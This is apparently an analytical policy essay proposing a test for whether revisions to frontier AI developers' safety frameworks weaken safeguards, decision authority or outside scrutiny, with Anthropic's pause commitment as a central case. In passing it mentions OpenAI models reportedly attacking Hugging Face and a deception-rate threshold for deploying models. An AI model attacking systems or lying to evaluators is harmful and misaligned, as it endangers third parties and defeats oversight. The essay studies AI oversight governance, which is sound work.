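| Strength | "Will not release" | "Will not deploy", with an exception | Same verb |
| Disclosure | General plans to share information, for example in model cards | A published report with evidence for the risk rating after safeguards | Stricter |
| Consequence | No external release | External release once safeguards have reduced the risk to Moderate or lower | Looser |

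The looser consequence is enough for a "yes". The wider scope and fuller disclosure count in Meta's favour, but the screener leaves them for the evaluation stage. Zhu also codes the commitment as weakened and flags that it moved in both directions.

The 2025 text supports two readings, so the screener cannot rule out a reduction in required safeguards. Meta could argue that the consequence of a High rating has not changed, because the High entry in the 2025 table also required it to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels". A model that reached Moderate could then presumably be released. On this reading, the 2026 wording describes the existing route more clearly. It also requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand attack. But elsewhere in the 2025 text, Meta promised not to release a High model externally and gave no exception.

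Meta's changelog also overstates one improvement. It presents "substantially contribute to" as a replacement for "uniquely enable" at both the High and Critical thresholds. But in 2025 only Critical depended on "uniquely enable", a standard met only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. High already had the lower standard of "significant uplift", so the new trigger matters mainly at Critical.

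A less prominent edit warrants a separate "yes" on whether required safeguards are reduced. In 2025, Meta limited access to a High model to "a core research team". It now promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls". An auditor could have checked the old commitment against the list of people with access, but the new one requires more control than usual without specifying how much.

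### Substitutes for a pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with its safety procedures. In October 2024, it replaced this general commitment with a clause on interim measures, which required it only to "act promptly" when a safeguard was missing. A narrower pause commitment, for some models still in training, lasted until 2026.

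Interim measures can give the same assurance as the missing safeguard, and when they do, customers get the model sooner at no extra risk. Anthropic also wrote that it had learned from its first year under the policy to build in more flexibility.

But the two versions differ in who is affected when a safeguard is late. A pause delays the developer's own work, which gives it a strong reason to finish the safeguard. With interim measures, development can continue, and the public is put at risk if the measures are weaker than the company believed. The new clause also had no deadline beyond "promptly", and it let two people inside the company judge whether the measures were equivalent. Zhu found no mention of the lost commitment in Anthropic's account of the revision.

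The screener should therefore answer "yes". The screener could answer "no" for a substitute if the framework named it in advance and the developer had already shown that it protected the model equally well.

### Fewer attackers to stop

A security commitment can also weaken while every listed control stays in place if it covers fewer types of attackers. Before May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as expert employees working under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

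A skilled engineer who steals the weights for money, with no government involved, is a sophisticated insider but not a state-compromised one. Unlike the old exclusion, the new one explicitly covers this engineer. It also adds an employee with ordinary skills whom a foreign state has recruited.

Anthropic may still protect its models against sophisticated insiders as well as before. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans to set up an insider threat programme, simulate insider attacks and require several people to authorise access to the weights. Since version 2.2, however, it can meet the standard even if a sophisticated insider could defeat all these measures. Insiders are hard to stop because they need some access to do their jobs, so Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change. Those reasons belong in the evaluation stage, and the answer at the screen is still "yes" because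 the standard requires less than it did.

DeepMind, by contrast, strengthened its security recommendations in April 2026. It now recommends "Security Level 2+" for its thresholds on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government to Level 2 of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Taken alone, that change gets a "no" on whether safeguards are reduced. But version 3.1 also lets DeepMind treat a lower level as adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities.

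### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a condition of this kind in 2025. According to Zhu, the second version of its framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI announced the clause in its changelog. The clause had no immediate effect on any safeguard, but it allows OpenAI to reduce protection later without another revision that could be screened. The answer is therefore "yes", because the question covers what a change *could* allow. The procedure OpenAI must follow before making an adjustment does not affect this answer, but it matters when someone evaluates how large the reduction is.

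Stelling and colleagues record that version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework let the company justify deployment by the small extra risk its model added relative to competitors', and that version 2.0 had no such provision. This is right for deployment, but version 2.0 already had a similar condition for security, which let DeepMind adjust its recommended security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.1, the comparison is with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". The condition therefore no longer requires some sign that the other models are harmless, only that they are less secure. A screener looking only for new clauses about rivals would miss this change to an existing clause.

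A reasonable argument for such clauses is that an attacker who can get the same help from an unprotected model gains little when a second developer drops its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

Unless two unprotected models always fail at the same tasks, the second adds some risk because it gives an attacker another chance where the first one fails. A developer that cites a rival's lack of safeguards to justify reducing its own should have to show how closely the two models' failures overlap.

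Stelling and colleagues also warn that one developer's lower standard becomes the baseline for the others. If several frameworks contain such a clause, a single careless release could loosen all of them. Each developer that followed would give the rest another reason not to tighten their safeguards again. Requiring the developer to restore its safeguards once the rival had fixed its own would reduce this danger.

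Parts of DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks already use baselines that a rival's release cannot shift. DeepMind measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI, and Meta's 2026 framework covers outcomes that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI. The same approach would work for safeguards, although a developer would then have to maintain some protections that make little difference while unprotected models are available.

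### When a named measure gives way to an outcome

Changes are hardest to classify when they replace a named measure with a required result. For example, a framework might stop requiring "real-time classifiers" and instead require whatever measures keep the risk of misuse acceptable.

Outcome rules have an advantage because a developer can comply with a rule that names a specific measure even after that measure stops working. If attackers learn to split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, a developer's classifiers may catch none of them. The developer would still be keeping its promise to run classifiers, but an outcome rule would require it to find something better. DeepMind argues that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose specific ones only when a model reaches a threshold.

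This argument is stronger for misuse than for security. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring of the frameworks, a developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 74% on containment, which includes protecting model weights, but only 40% on safeguards for deployed models. They suggest that security teams can draw on established protocols, but that no such protocols exist for deployment safeguards. A developer therefore has less excuse for dropping a named security measure than a named misuse filter.

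Under an outcome rule, the required outcome can change while the text stays the same. Suppose a framework requires risk to be "acceptable", and the developer considers it acceptable when its safeguards block 99% of serious attempts at misuse. If the developer later decides that 98% is enough, the number of successful attempts doubles, from 10 to 20 in every thousand. There is no revision to screen, because the framework still says "acceptable". If the framework had stated the 99% figure, the developer would have had to revise it.

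No agreed definition of "acceptable" risk prevents this. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that there is no consensus or clear framework for deciding what counts as acceptable. Stelling and colleagues add that a developer without a stated risk tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses. The reasoning is then circular, because the safeguards are adequate if the risk is acceptable, and the risk is acceptable because the developer considers the safeguards adequate.

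Under DeepMind's current framework, an internal governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, it may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, what rival models offer and how often misuse has occurred. These factors are all relevant, but the framework does not specify how much weight each one gets, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply. DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

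Some outcome rules are much easier to check. Until June 2026, one of xAI's criteria for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The limit was lenient, but anyone able to run the test could see whether a model met it. xAI then replaced it with another outcome rule, but the new "risk acceptance criteria", which include a margin of security, are unspecified, so outsiders have nothing to measure.

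### Who sets the level, and who can check it

The proposed rule is that replacing a named measure with an outcome gets a "no" only if three things are true:

- The framework, or a body outside the company, fixes the acceptable level before the developer knows how the model performs.
- Someone outside the company can check whether a particular model meets that level.
- The level is at least as protective as the measure it replaces.

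If any of these is missing or uncertain, the change goes to the evaluation stage. A nuclear operator that replaces the lock on a valve with a procedure must also evaluate the change.

None of the three outcome clauses below passes, though they fall short by different amounts.

| Clause | Who sets the acceptable level | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: interim measures | The ASL-3 standard supplies the benchmark, and two company officers judge whether a measure matches it | Only if Anthropic publishes its evidence and reasoning |
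| Meta, 2026: High models | The framework defines Moderate, and company officers judge whether a model is there | Partly, through a published report that Meta may redact |
| DeepMind, 2026: remaining risk of misuse | An internal governance function | Not under the framework, which does not commit DeepMind to publishing the safety case |

Meta comes closest. It defines a Moderate model as one that could not substantially contribute to any of its threat scenarios, and it promises to publish evidence for the rating. But "substantially" is open to interpretation, and Meta withholds the detailed steps of the scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Withholding them is sensible, since a full description could help an attacker. Meta could still satisfy the second condition by letting an independent laboratory see the scenarios in confidence, rerun the tests and publish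 its conclusion.

A developer that wants flexibility could also keep the named measure as a minimum and permit any replacement that performs at least as well. Suppose the old filter blocks 99% of attempts at misuse. To show with 95% confidence that a new safeguard blocks at least 99%, testers would need it to block 299 independent attempts without a failure. They should design those attempts after studying the new safeguard, because real attackers will adapt to it, and attacks written for the old filter could make almost any replacement look good.

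## Testing whether decision authority or outside scrutiny shifts

A revision can leave every threshold, test and safeguard as it was and still change which models a company releases. Someone has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Two honest people can read the same test results differently, and the one who has promised customers a launch date has a reason to read them favourably. The proposed authority question is:

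> Could this change move a decision to someone less independent or harder to identify, or give outsiders less to see, test or challenge?

Independence matters even when the number of approvals stays the same. Suppose a release needs two approvals, and each approver would wrongly pass an unsafe model with probability *q*. The second approver simply follows the first with probability *r*, and otherwise judges independently. Then

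chance that both pass an unsafe model = *q*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*].

If *q* is 20% and the second approver never defers, both pass an unsafe model 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if the second approver defers half the time, and to 20% if they always defer. The numbers are invented, but a reorganisation that makes one approver report to the other could raise the rate in this way while the framework still requires two signatures.

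Developers are also unlikely to tell readers about such changes. In Zhu's data, governance had the highest strict silence rate of any category, at 78% of the 67 material governance changes in revisions that came with an account. The lenient rate was 36%. The 95% interval for the strict rate (66% to 86%) overlaps with the interval for testing methods, so governance may rank first by chance.

### Five powers

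"Who decides?" covers at least five separate powers, and a revision can move one without the others.

- **Judging that a threshold is reached.** OpenAI used this power when it designated Astra as Critical.
- **Accepting safeguards as sufficient.** The holder decides whether the evidence for a filter or security measure is good enough.
- **Granting exceptions.** The holder can let a model proceed on terms other than the usual ones, as two Anthropic officers could under the interim-measures clause of 2024.
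- **Vetoing a release.** An adviser can object to a release, but only someone with a veto can stop it.
- **Amending the framework.** The holder can redefine the other four powers.

The table shows who holds them under Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's second version and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve each risk report | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |
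| Accepting safeguards | The same two officers | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | An internal governance function |
| Granting exceptions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if a decision relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' risks | Leadership, for instance after a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards | Unclear |
| Vetoing a release | The two officers, joined by the board and trust in the case above | Leadership, whose decisions the board can reverse | The governance function, for wide release of a model at a threshold |
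| Amending the framework | The board, consulting the trust, on a proposal from the two officers | Leadership, after the group's review | Unclear |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, elects some of the company's directors. For most risk reports, Anthropic tells the trust and the board only after the two officers have approved the report. The trust and the board can then question the decision, but the policy gives them no veto over it. The table understates the board's influence, since directors can normally overrule or replace a chief executive.

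The Responsible Scaling Officer has a part in all five powers. Besides approving decisions about models, the officer interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. The officer is an employee, and employees normally answer to the chief executive, so their two approvals may not be independent. A revision that changed how the company appoints or dismisses the officer should therefore get a "yes", even if the officer's duties stayed the same.

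The gaps in DeepMind's column are also a problem for screening, because a reader who cannot tell who holds a power today cannot notice when that power passes to someone else.

### When a new title is only a new title

Companies reorganise often, and sending every new job title for review would waste time. The nuclear rule on plant changes is little help because it leaves most organisational changes to other controls. One is in the eCFR's *§ 53.1565 Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, which applies to plants licensed under Part 53 of the NRC's regulations. It covers, among other things, quality assurance, meaning the people and procedures that check whether safety-related work meets its requirements.

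The operator of a running plant may change its quality assurance programme without prior approval if the change does not reduce the commitments the NRC accepted. Three kinds of organisational change do not count as reductions. The operator may replace specific job titles with generic ones that "clearly denote the position function", adding a description where necessary. It may use generic organisation charts if they show how functions relate and who has which authority and responsibility. It may also reorganise if the people who perform quality assurance keep their authority and organisational freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

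The operator must send the NRC even those changes that reduce nothing. If a change is a reduction, the operator must also explain it and wait for approval. The NRC treats the change as accepted if it hasn't replied within 60 days.

The nuclear rule looks past the name of an office to its function and independence, and a screen for safety frameworks can do the same. Under the proposed test, a change of office gets a "no" only if it meets all three conditions:

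- **Identity.** The new text still points to a particular office, by title or by function, so that an employee or auditor could find out who holds it.
- **Power.** The new holder can do everything the old one could, including refuse.
- **Independence.** The new holder is at least as free from the people responsible for the model's launch date, cost and revenue.

If Anthropic renamed its Responsible Scaling Officer "Head of Frontier Risk" but kept the duties and reporting line, the change would pass the test. It would fail on independence if the new head also ran product launches.

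The same nuclear regulation helps to define independence. It requires plants to have their security programmes reviewed by people who neither manage the programmes nor are directly responsible for carrying them out. For a safety framework, that would exclude anyone who manages the model's release or built the safeguards under review. Excluding the builders is easy to forget, because they may care a great deal about safety and still be poor judges of their own work.

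The screen tests only whether a revision might have weakened an existing check, not who should hold a given power. An extra veto can block harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and a committee may make worse decisions than one expert.

### From named councils to a "governance function"

DeepMind's change is a hard case because the new wording resembles the generic titles that the nuclear rule allows. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils. Zhu records that version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind may simply have wanted wording that would stay accurate after the next reorganisation.

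The new phrase still doesn't identify the responsible body. A generic title such as "quality assurance manager" describes what the person does and identifies one office. "Appropriate governance function" could describe a council, a committee of product executives or a single vice-president, and DeepMind chooses which is appropriate. Outsiders can't check the body's power or independence without knowing which body it is. Zhu codes the change as a weakening, and the screener should answer "yes".

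No longer naming a council mainly reduces accountability, since a named council can be as compliant as an unnamed one. A regulator or journalist can ask who sits on a named council and notice if it stops meeting. DeepMind could restore most of this accountability in two sentences by stating what kind of body decides, who sits on it and whom it answers to.

Anthropic made a less visible change to the review of its risk reports. In version 3.0, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would provide comprehensive feedback on each draft. By version 3.4, it instead promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and adds that it may use the feedback to improve the report. The change fails on independence because the drafters' closest colleagues could now supply all the feedback, although using criticism to correct a draft is sensible. The nearest entry in Anthropic's changelog mentions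 a change in how the company uses internal feedback, but not who gives it.

In an earlier shift of authority over thresholds, Anthropic dropped its original approach of having its board approve evaluations in advance. In October 2024 it began arguing case by case that its models were far enough below each threshold. The company explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for pre-approval to be practical. That is a real difficulty, since a board that meets a few times a year could hold up better tests. But pre-approval had the advantage of settling what would count as a warning before anyone knew the results, whereas staff who argue case by case can choose their emphasis after seeing them. Boards could keep that advantage by approving the standard of proof and leaving the choice of tests to staff.

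### Access that outsiders can count on

Outside scrutiny can decline without any change in who decides. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, so that others could test its models in greater depth. Only a clause on third-party evaluation remains in the second version, and OpenAI can apply it at its discretion. Zhu found no mention of this change among the twelve items in the changelog.

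OpenAI may give outsiders as much access as before, or more. But the new clause would allow it to refuse all government access, which would have broken the old promise. The difference would appear when the company expected an unwelcome result or wanted to protect a launch, which is when evidence from outside tests is most useful. The screener should therefore answer "yes" whenever required access becomes optional.

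xAI changed who tests its safeguards. Between February and August 2025, it replaced a commitment to external red-teaming, and Zhu codes the replacement as weaker on the question of who acts. Employees can make excellent attackers, since they know the system and need no introduction to it. They also work for the company whose release their findings might delay.

Two days after issuing the August version, xAI replaced the file. The new file dropped "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from a list of organisations that had helped identify topics for its biological-weapons filters. Zhu judged the edit immaterial because the sentence described past work and contained no commitment about the future. The screen would pass the edit for the same reason, even though removing a government body looks more alarming than rewording a sentence about red-teaming.

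Anthropic strengthened outside scrutiny in April 2026. Version 3.2 lets the trust request an external review of a risk report, and the company must now get the trust's approval of the reviewers, where before it only had to consult the trust. Taken alone, these changes get a "no" on this part of the test.

Anthropic had promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. In July, version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest of the regular-clearance staff. The company reasons that it is growing and that some facts are too sensitive to circulate so widely. Yet it also relies on these internal readers to object if the public version leaves out too much. A floor of 200 people is still substantial, but it becomes a smaller share of the company as the company grows.

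The other change lets different external reviewers read different sections, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. Specialists may judge the sections in their field better than a generalist would. But an argument can fail because two sections rely on incompatible assumptions, and no external reviewer has to read both anymore. Anthropic could address this by having one reviewer read the complete report and dividing only the detailed work.

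A revised threshold can also reduce scrutiny indirectly. Anthropic guarantees a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In July it decided that a model does not cross this threshold if AI merely offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress, so such a model would not trigger the guaranteed review. Anthropic explains the new threshold at length in the changelog but does not mention this effect. The trust could still request a review, which limits the loss of scrutiny, but a screener should search the framework for every clause that uses a revised threshold, including those about publication and review.

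### Shifts that leave the text unchanged

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks (relayed by Dent, 2026, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) dates the reported closure to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk.

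OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The outlet acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

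The two accounts disagree about whether the team still exists, but agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects. That arrangement matters more for the screen than whether it is called a team. Constantin's article argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. This could matter for a model whose hacking skill also helps it to automate research, since each specialist might regard the combination as another's problem. However, a shared head of safety can combine the specialists' findings, and reporting to that person leaves them more independent than reporting to a product manager would. Neither account establishes whether the specialists have other duties tied to releases, or how their authority compares with the old team's, so the answer is "cannot tell".

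A comparison of framework versions would have missed this, because OpenAI had not revised the text. Scrutiny can also increase without a revision. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and has begun working with them. He hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Until a commitment like this is in the framework, the company could withdraw it without triggering the screening test.

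The authority question therefore needs its own trigger. Developers should have to answer it whenever they close, merge or leave vacant an office that holds one of the five powers, or change whom that office reports to. The same should apply to teams that prepare the evidence for those decisions, because an executive with formal power to stop a release can do little with it if nobody is left to report that the model is dangerous.

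## Whether improvements elsewhere can offset a weakened commitment

A developer may loosen one commitment, tighten another, and ask readers to judge the revision as a whole. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is the largest example so far. It dropped the commitment to pause and added regular Risk Reports, external review of some reports, and a published list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Williams and Freund describe the Risk Reports and the Roadmap as compensation for what Anthropic removed.

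### Three rules for the same revision

The proposed test could handle such an offset in three ways:

1. **No offsets.** The evaluator judges each weakening as though the developer had changed nothing else.
2. **Offsets at the evaluation stage.** The screener ignores improvements, but the evaluator may weigh any of them against the weakening.
3. **Offsets for the same failure.** The screener ignores improvements, and the evaluator counts one only if it protects against the failure that the weakened commitment guarded against.

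Under all of these rules, improvements do not count at the screening stage, which ignores the size of effects. Version 3.0 would therefore reach the evaluation stage whichever rule is used.

If the test allowed no offsets, the evaluator would count the lost limit on Anthropic's actions but not anything Anthropic added. The result would be the same if Anthropic had added nothing, so the rule would give developers little reason to add improvements.

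If the evaluator may weigh any improvement against the weakened commitment, the revision could pass. Someone might reasonably decide that regular reports are worth more than a pause that was unlikely to happen. But reports and pauses have no common unit of measurement, so the result would depend heavily on who did the weighing.

Under the same-failure rule, the evaluator first has to identify the failure that the original commitment was meant to prevent. Anthropic's pause commitment was meant to prevent the company from going ahead with a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready. Publishing reports about that danger would not offset a weaker pause commitment, because the company could still go ahead with the model. A firm commitment to have particular safeguards in place before training would count as an offset.

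### Mixed changes at a nuclear plant

NEI 96-07, the American nuclear industry's manual, explicitly requires a change with both good and bad effects to go on to the evaluation, and the NRC's inspection manual repeats this rule. A 2016 discussion draft on digital equipment, which reproduces much of NEI's screening text, adds that the evaluation should focus on the adverse effects.

The draft's example is a backup diesel generator that, according to the safety analysis, will start within 12 seconds. A new relay that slows the start from 10 seconds to 12 needs no evaluation, but one that slows it to 13 does. This holds even if the operator has already redone the calculations and shown that the reactor core would still get enough cooling, because that proof counts only at the evaluation stage.

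The evaluation applies each criterion separately, so extra protection against the consequences of an accident can't offset a higher chance of one. An operator also can't avoid NRC review by pairing a change that would need approval on its own with a separate change that adds caution.

The one exception is that operators may evaluate changes together if they depend on each other. In NEI's example, upgrading a pump may also require a change to its cooling water. If the new pump ran hotter but the extra cooling kept it just as reliable, the operator could presumably count the cooling as an offset because, much as in the same-failure rule, both changes affect the likelihood of the same malfunction.

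NEI's February 2000 draft also lets operators link changes that they make "collectively to address a design or operational issue". The NRC's inspection manual describes a narrower link between changes that operators cannot separate for functional reasons. An AI test should use the narrower link, because a developer could describe almost any rewrite as addressing one issue.

Anthropic could have kept publishing reports on its safeguards without dropping its pause commitment. In May 2025, while the old policy was in force, it published one that it now calls a "proto-Risk Report".

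Anthropic has a partial answer. It says the threat of a costly pause discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. The same threat could distort a Risk Report, in which case dropping the pause would make the reports more accurate. But a company could also reduce the distortion by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it added

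The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was on the way to causing a catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception. If a rival passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

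Before Version 3.0, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with less demanding ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The earlier policy also required security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing more capable models. Version 3.0 instead recommends that level of security for the whole industry.

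Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The table compares Anthropic's main additions with what the pause was meant to do.

| Addition | Failure it guards against | How firmly it binds | Does it do the pause's job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports every three to six months | People inside and outside the company misjudging the risk | Anthropic must publish, but may proceed whatever the report concludes | No |
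| External review | Errors or slanted reasoning in the reports | Required only in certain circumstances | No |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Safeguards arriving late | Public goals, not hard commitments | Partly, if Anthropic meets the goals |
| ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do | Anthropic lowering its present safeguards because a rival has weaker ones | Firm | Partly, for chemical and biological weapons |
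| Matching a rival's more effective safeguards | Anthropic falling behind the best protection in the industry | A significant effort, if the cost is comparable | Partly, once a rival has moved first |

The ASL-3 promise is the least noticed of these and the closest to a true offset. Anthropic already had those protections, but the escape clause would have let it reduce them. It now promises to keep them whatever its competitors do.

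The reports may add less than they seem to, because their contents appear, according to Williams and Freund, broadly consistent with what California and the EU's code of practice already expect companies to report. A developer should get no credit for doing what the law requires, though publishing the information would still be an improvement where the law requires only a confidential report. Williams and Freund also credit Anthropic with explaining why it decided to proceed, which no other frontier company does in a structured way.

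### The argument over the exchange

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while others carried on, less careful developers could take the lead and set the pace for everyone. Anthropic would also lose influence and some of its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic adds that its thresholds had not worked as planned. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported still gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This left the company with a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

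Some of the safeguards planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher standards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund side with Anthropic after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. The third option, which they think was best, was to drop the promise openly and add other measures.

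In listing their concerns, they also write that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Either would have come closer to offsetting the weakened commitment, with fairly little burden on the company. They also worry that other companies will loosen their own commitments without adopting the additions.

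In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but objects that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In Mowshowitz's view, "only statements of intent" remain.

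When a developer breaks one promise and offers another to offset it, outsiders have less reason to trust the new one. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to improvements that outsiders can verify or enforce than to improvements that require trust.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, concedes that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. But he considers version 3.0 an improvement because it gives outsiders more substance to criticise, and he asks them to test the methods in the Risk Reports. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues by Mowshowitz's summary that binding commitments are risky when a company knows too little to choose them well.

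Mowshowitz also worries that the competition argument has no natural limit. A company can nearly always point to a less careful rival, so the argument could justify going ahead at almost any level of risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company will do as well as its competitors or better if all of them are "transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risk, so one careless competitor would release Anthropic from that promise.

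Another LessWrong commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up useful safeguards, its leaders should have been campaigning loudly to change the rules. Williams and Freund made a milder version of this argument. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would require testing and audits, limit the speed at which AI systems improve themselves, and pace frontier development.

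### Can transparency replace a limit on action?

A promise to pause protects the public only if the developer declares that a model is dangerous and then keeps its word. A report protects the public only if it makes the danger clear and somebody then acts on it. Let

- *d* be the chance that the developer declares the danger under the old policy,
- *k* the chance that it then pauses,
- *r* the chance that a report makes the danger clear, and
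- *a* the chance that someone with the power to stop the model does so in time.

Reports protect at least as well as the promise if

*r* · *a* ≥ *d* · *k*.

Suppose the developer would declare the danger half the time and pause in one out of five of those cases. The promise to pause then works 10% of the time. If reports make the danger clear 90% of the time, someone would have to act on 11% of those reports to match the promise. If the developer would instead pause in four out of five cases, the promise works 40% of the time, and someone would have to act on 44% of those reports.

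The numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw little value in the promise. Weakening it was a much greater loss for people who had believed it.

Anthropic's own reasoning also casts doubt on whether the reports can offset the weakened commitment. In February it wrote that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that the subject had received little federal attention. This made pausing alone less attractive, but it also meant that few people in power were likely to act on a worrying report. The outlook may have improved since then. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

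The formula leaves out the protection a promise can give even if it is never triggered. Anthropic says its old policy led staff to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, because the company treated those filters as a requirement for launching models. It hopes the Roadmap will have a similar effect. Mowshowitz doubts this because missing an aspiration is less embarrassing than breaking a commitment.

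A danger can also grow a little from one report to the next without any report prompting a decision. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed limit forces a decision at a particular point, even if that point is somewhat arbitrary. Reports could also force a decision if the developer stated in advance which findings would make it hold a model back.

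To judge Anthropic's exchange, a reader would need to know how close its models had come to triggering a pause, which safeguards those models lacked, which additions were new, and what a Risk Report would have to conclude before Anthropic stopped. Williams and Freund point out that the company could publish a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and still justify releasing the model. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a report changed a decision, confirmed by someone who had read the unredacted version.

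### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic delayed new models even though it had dropped the commitment nine months earlier. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Existing models remained available.

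Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

This delay is evidence for Anthropic's side, because no specific incident forced it and no clause in Anthropic's policy required it. The old commitment, by contrast, seems never to have produced a pause. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether it would, and by April the market probability was about zero.

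The strength of this evidence depends partly on how much the delay hurt Anthropic. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that hurt it significantly. Six weeks is a modest delay, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage, though the share price doesn't show how much research time Anthropic gave up.

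Nolan also notes that the announcement came as criticism from the AI safety community was growing. If the criticism prompted the delay, public pressure can restrain a company without a binding promise, as supporters of transparency hope, though the restraint would last only as long as the pressure did.

Even a costly pause would be only one case from which to judge Anthropic's discretion. Suppose a reader thinks that discretion is equally likely to be reliable, so that the company holds back in nine out of ten cases where it should, or unreliable, so that it does so in three out of ten. One clear case of restraint would raise the chance that it is reliable from 50% to 75%, and three in a row would raise it to 96%. The calculation assumes that the reader would hear about the cases in which Anthropic should have held back and did not, which are much less likely to make the news.

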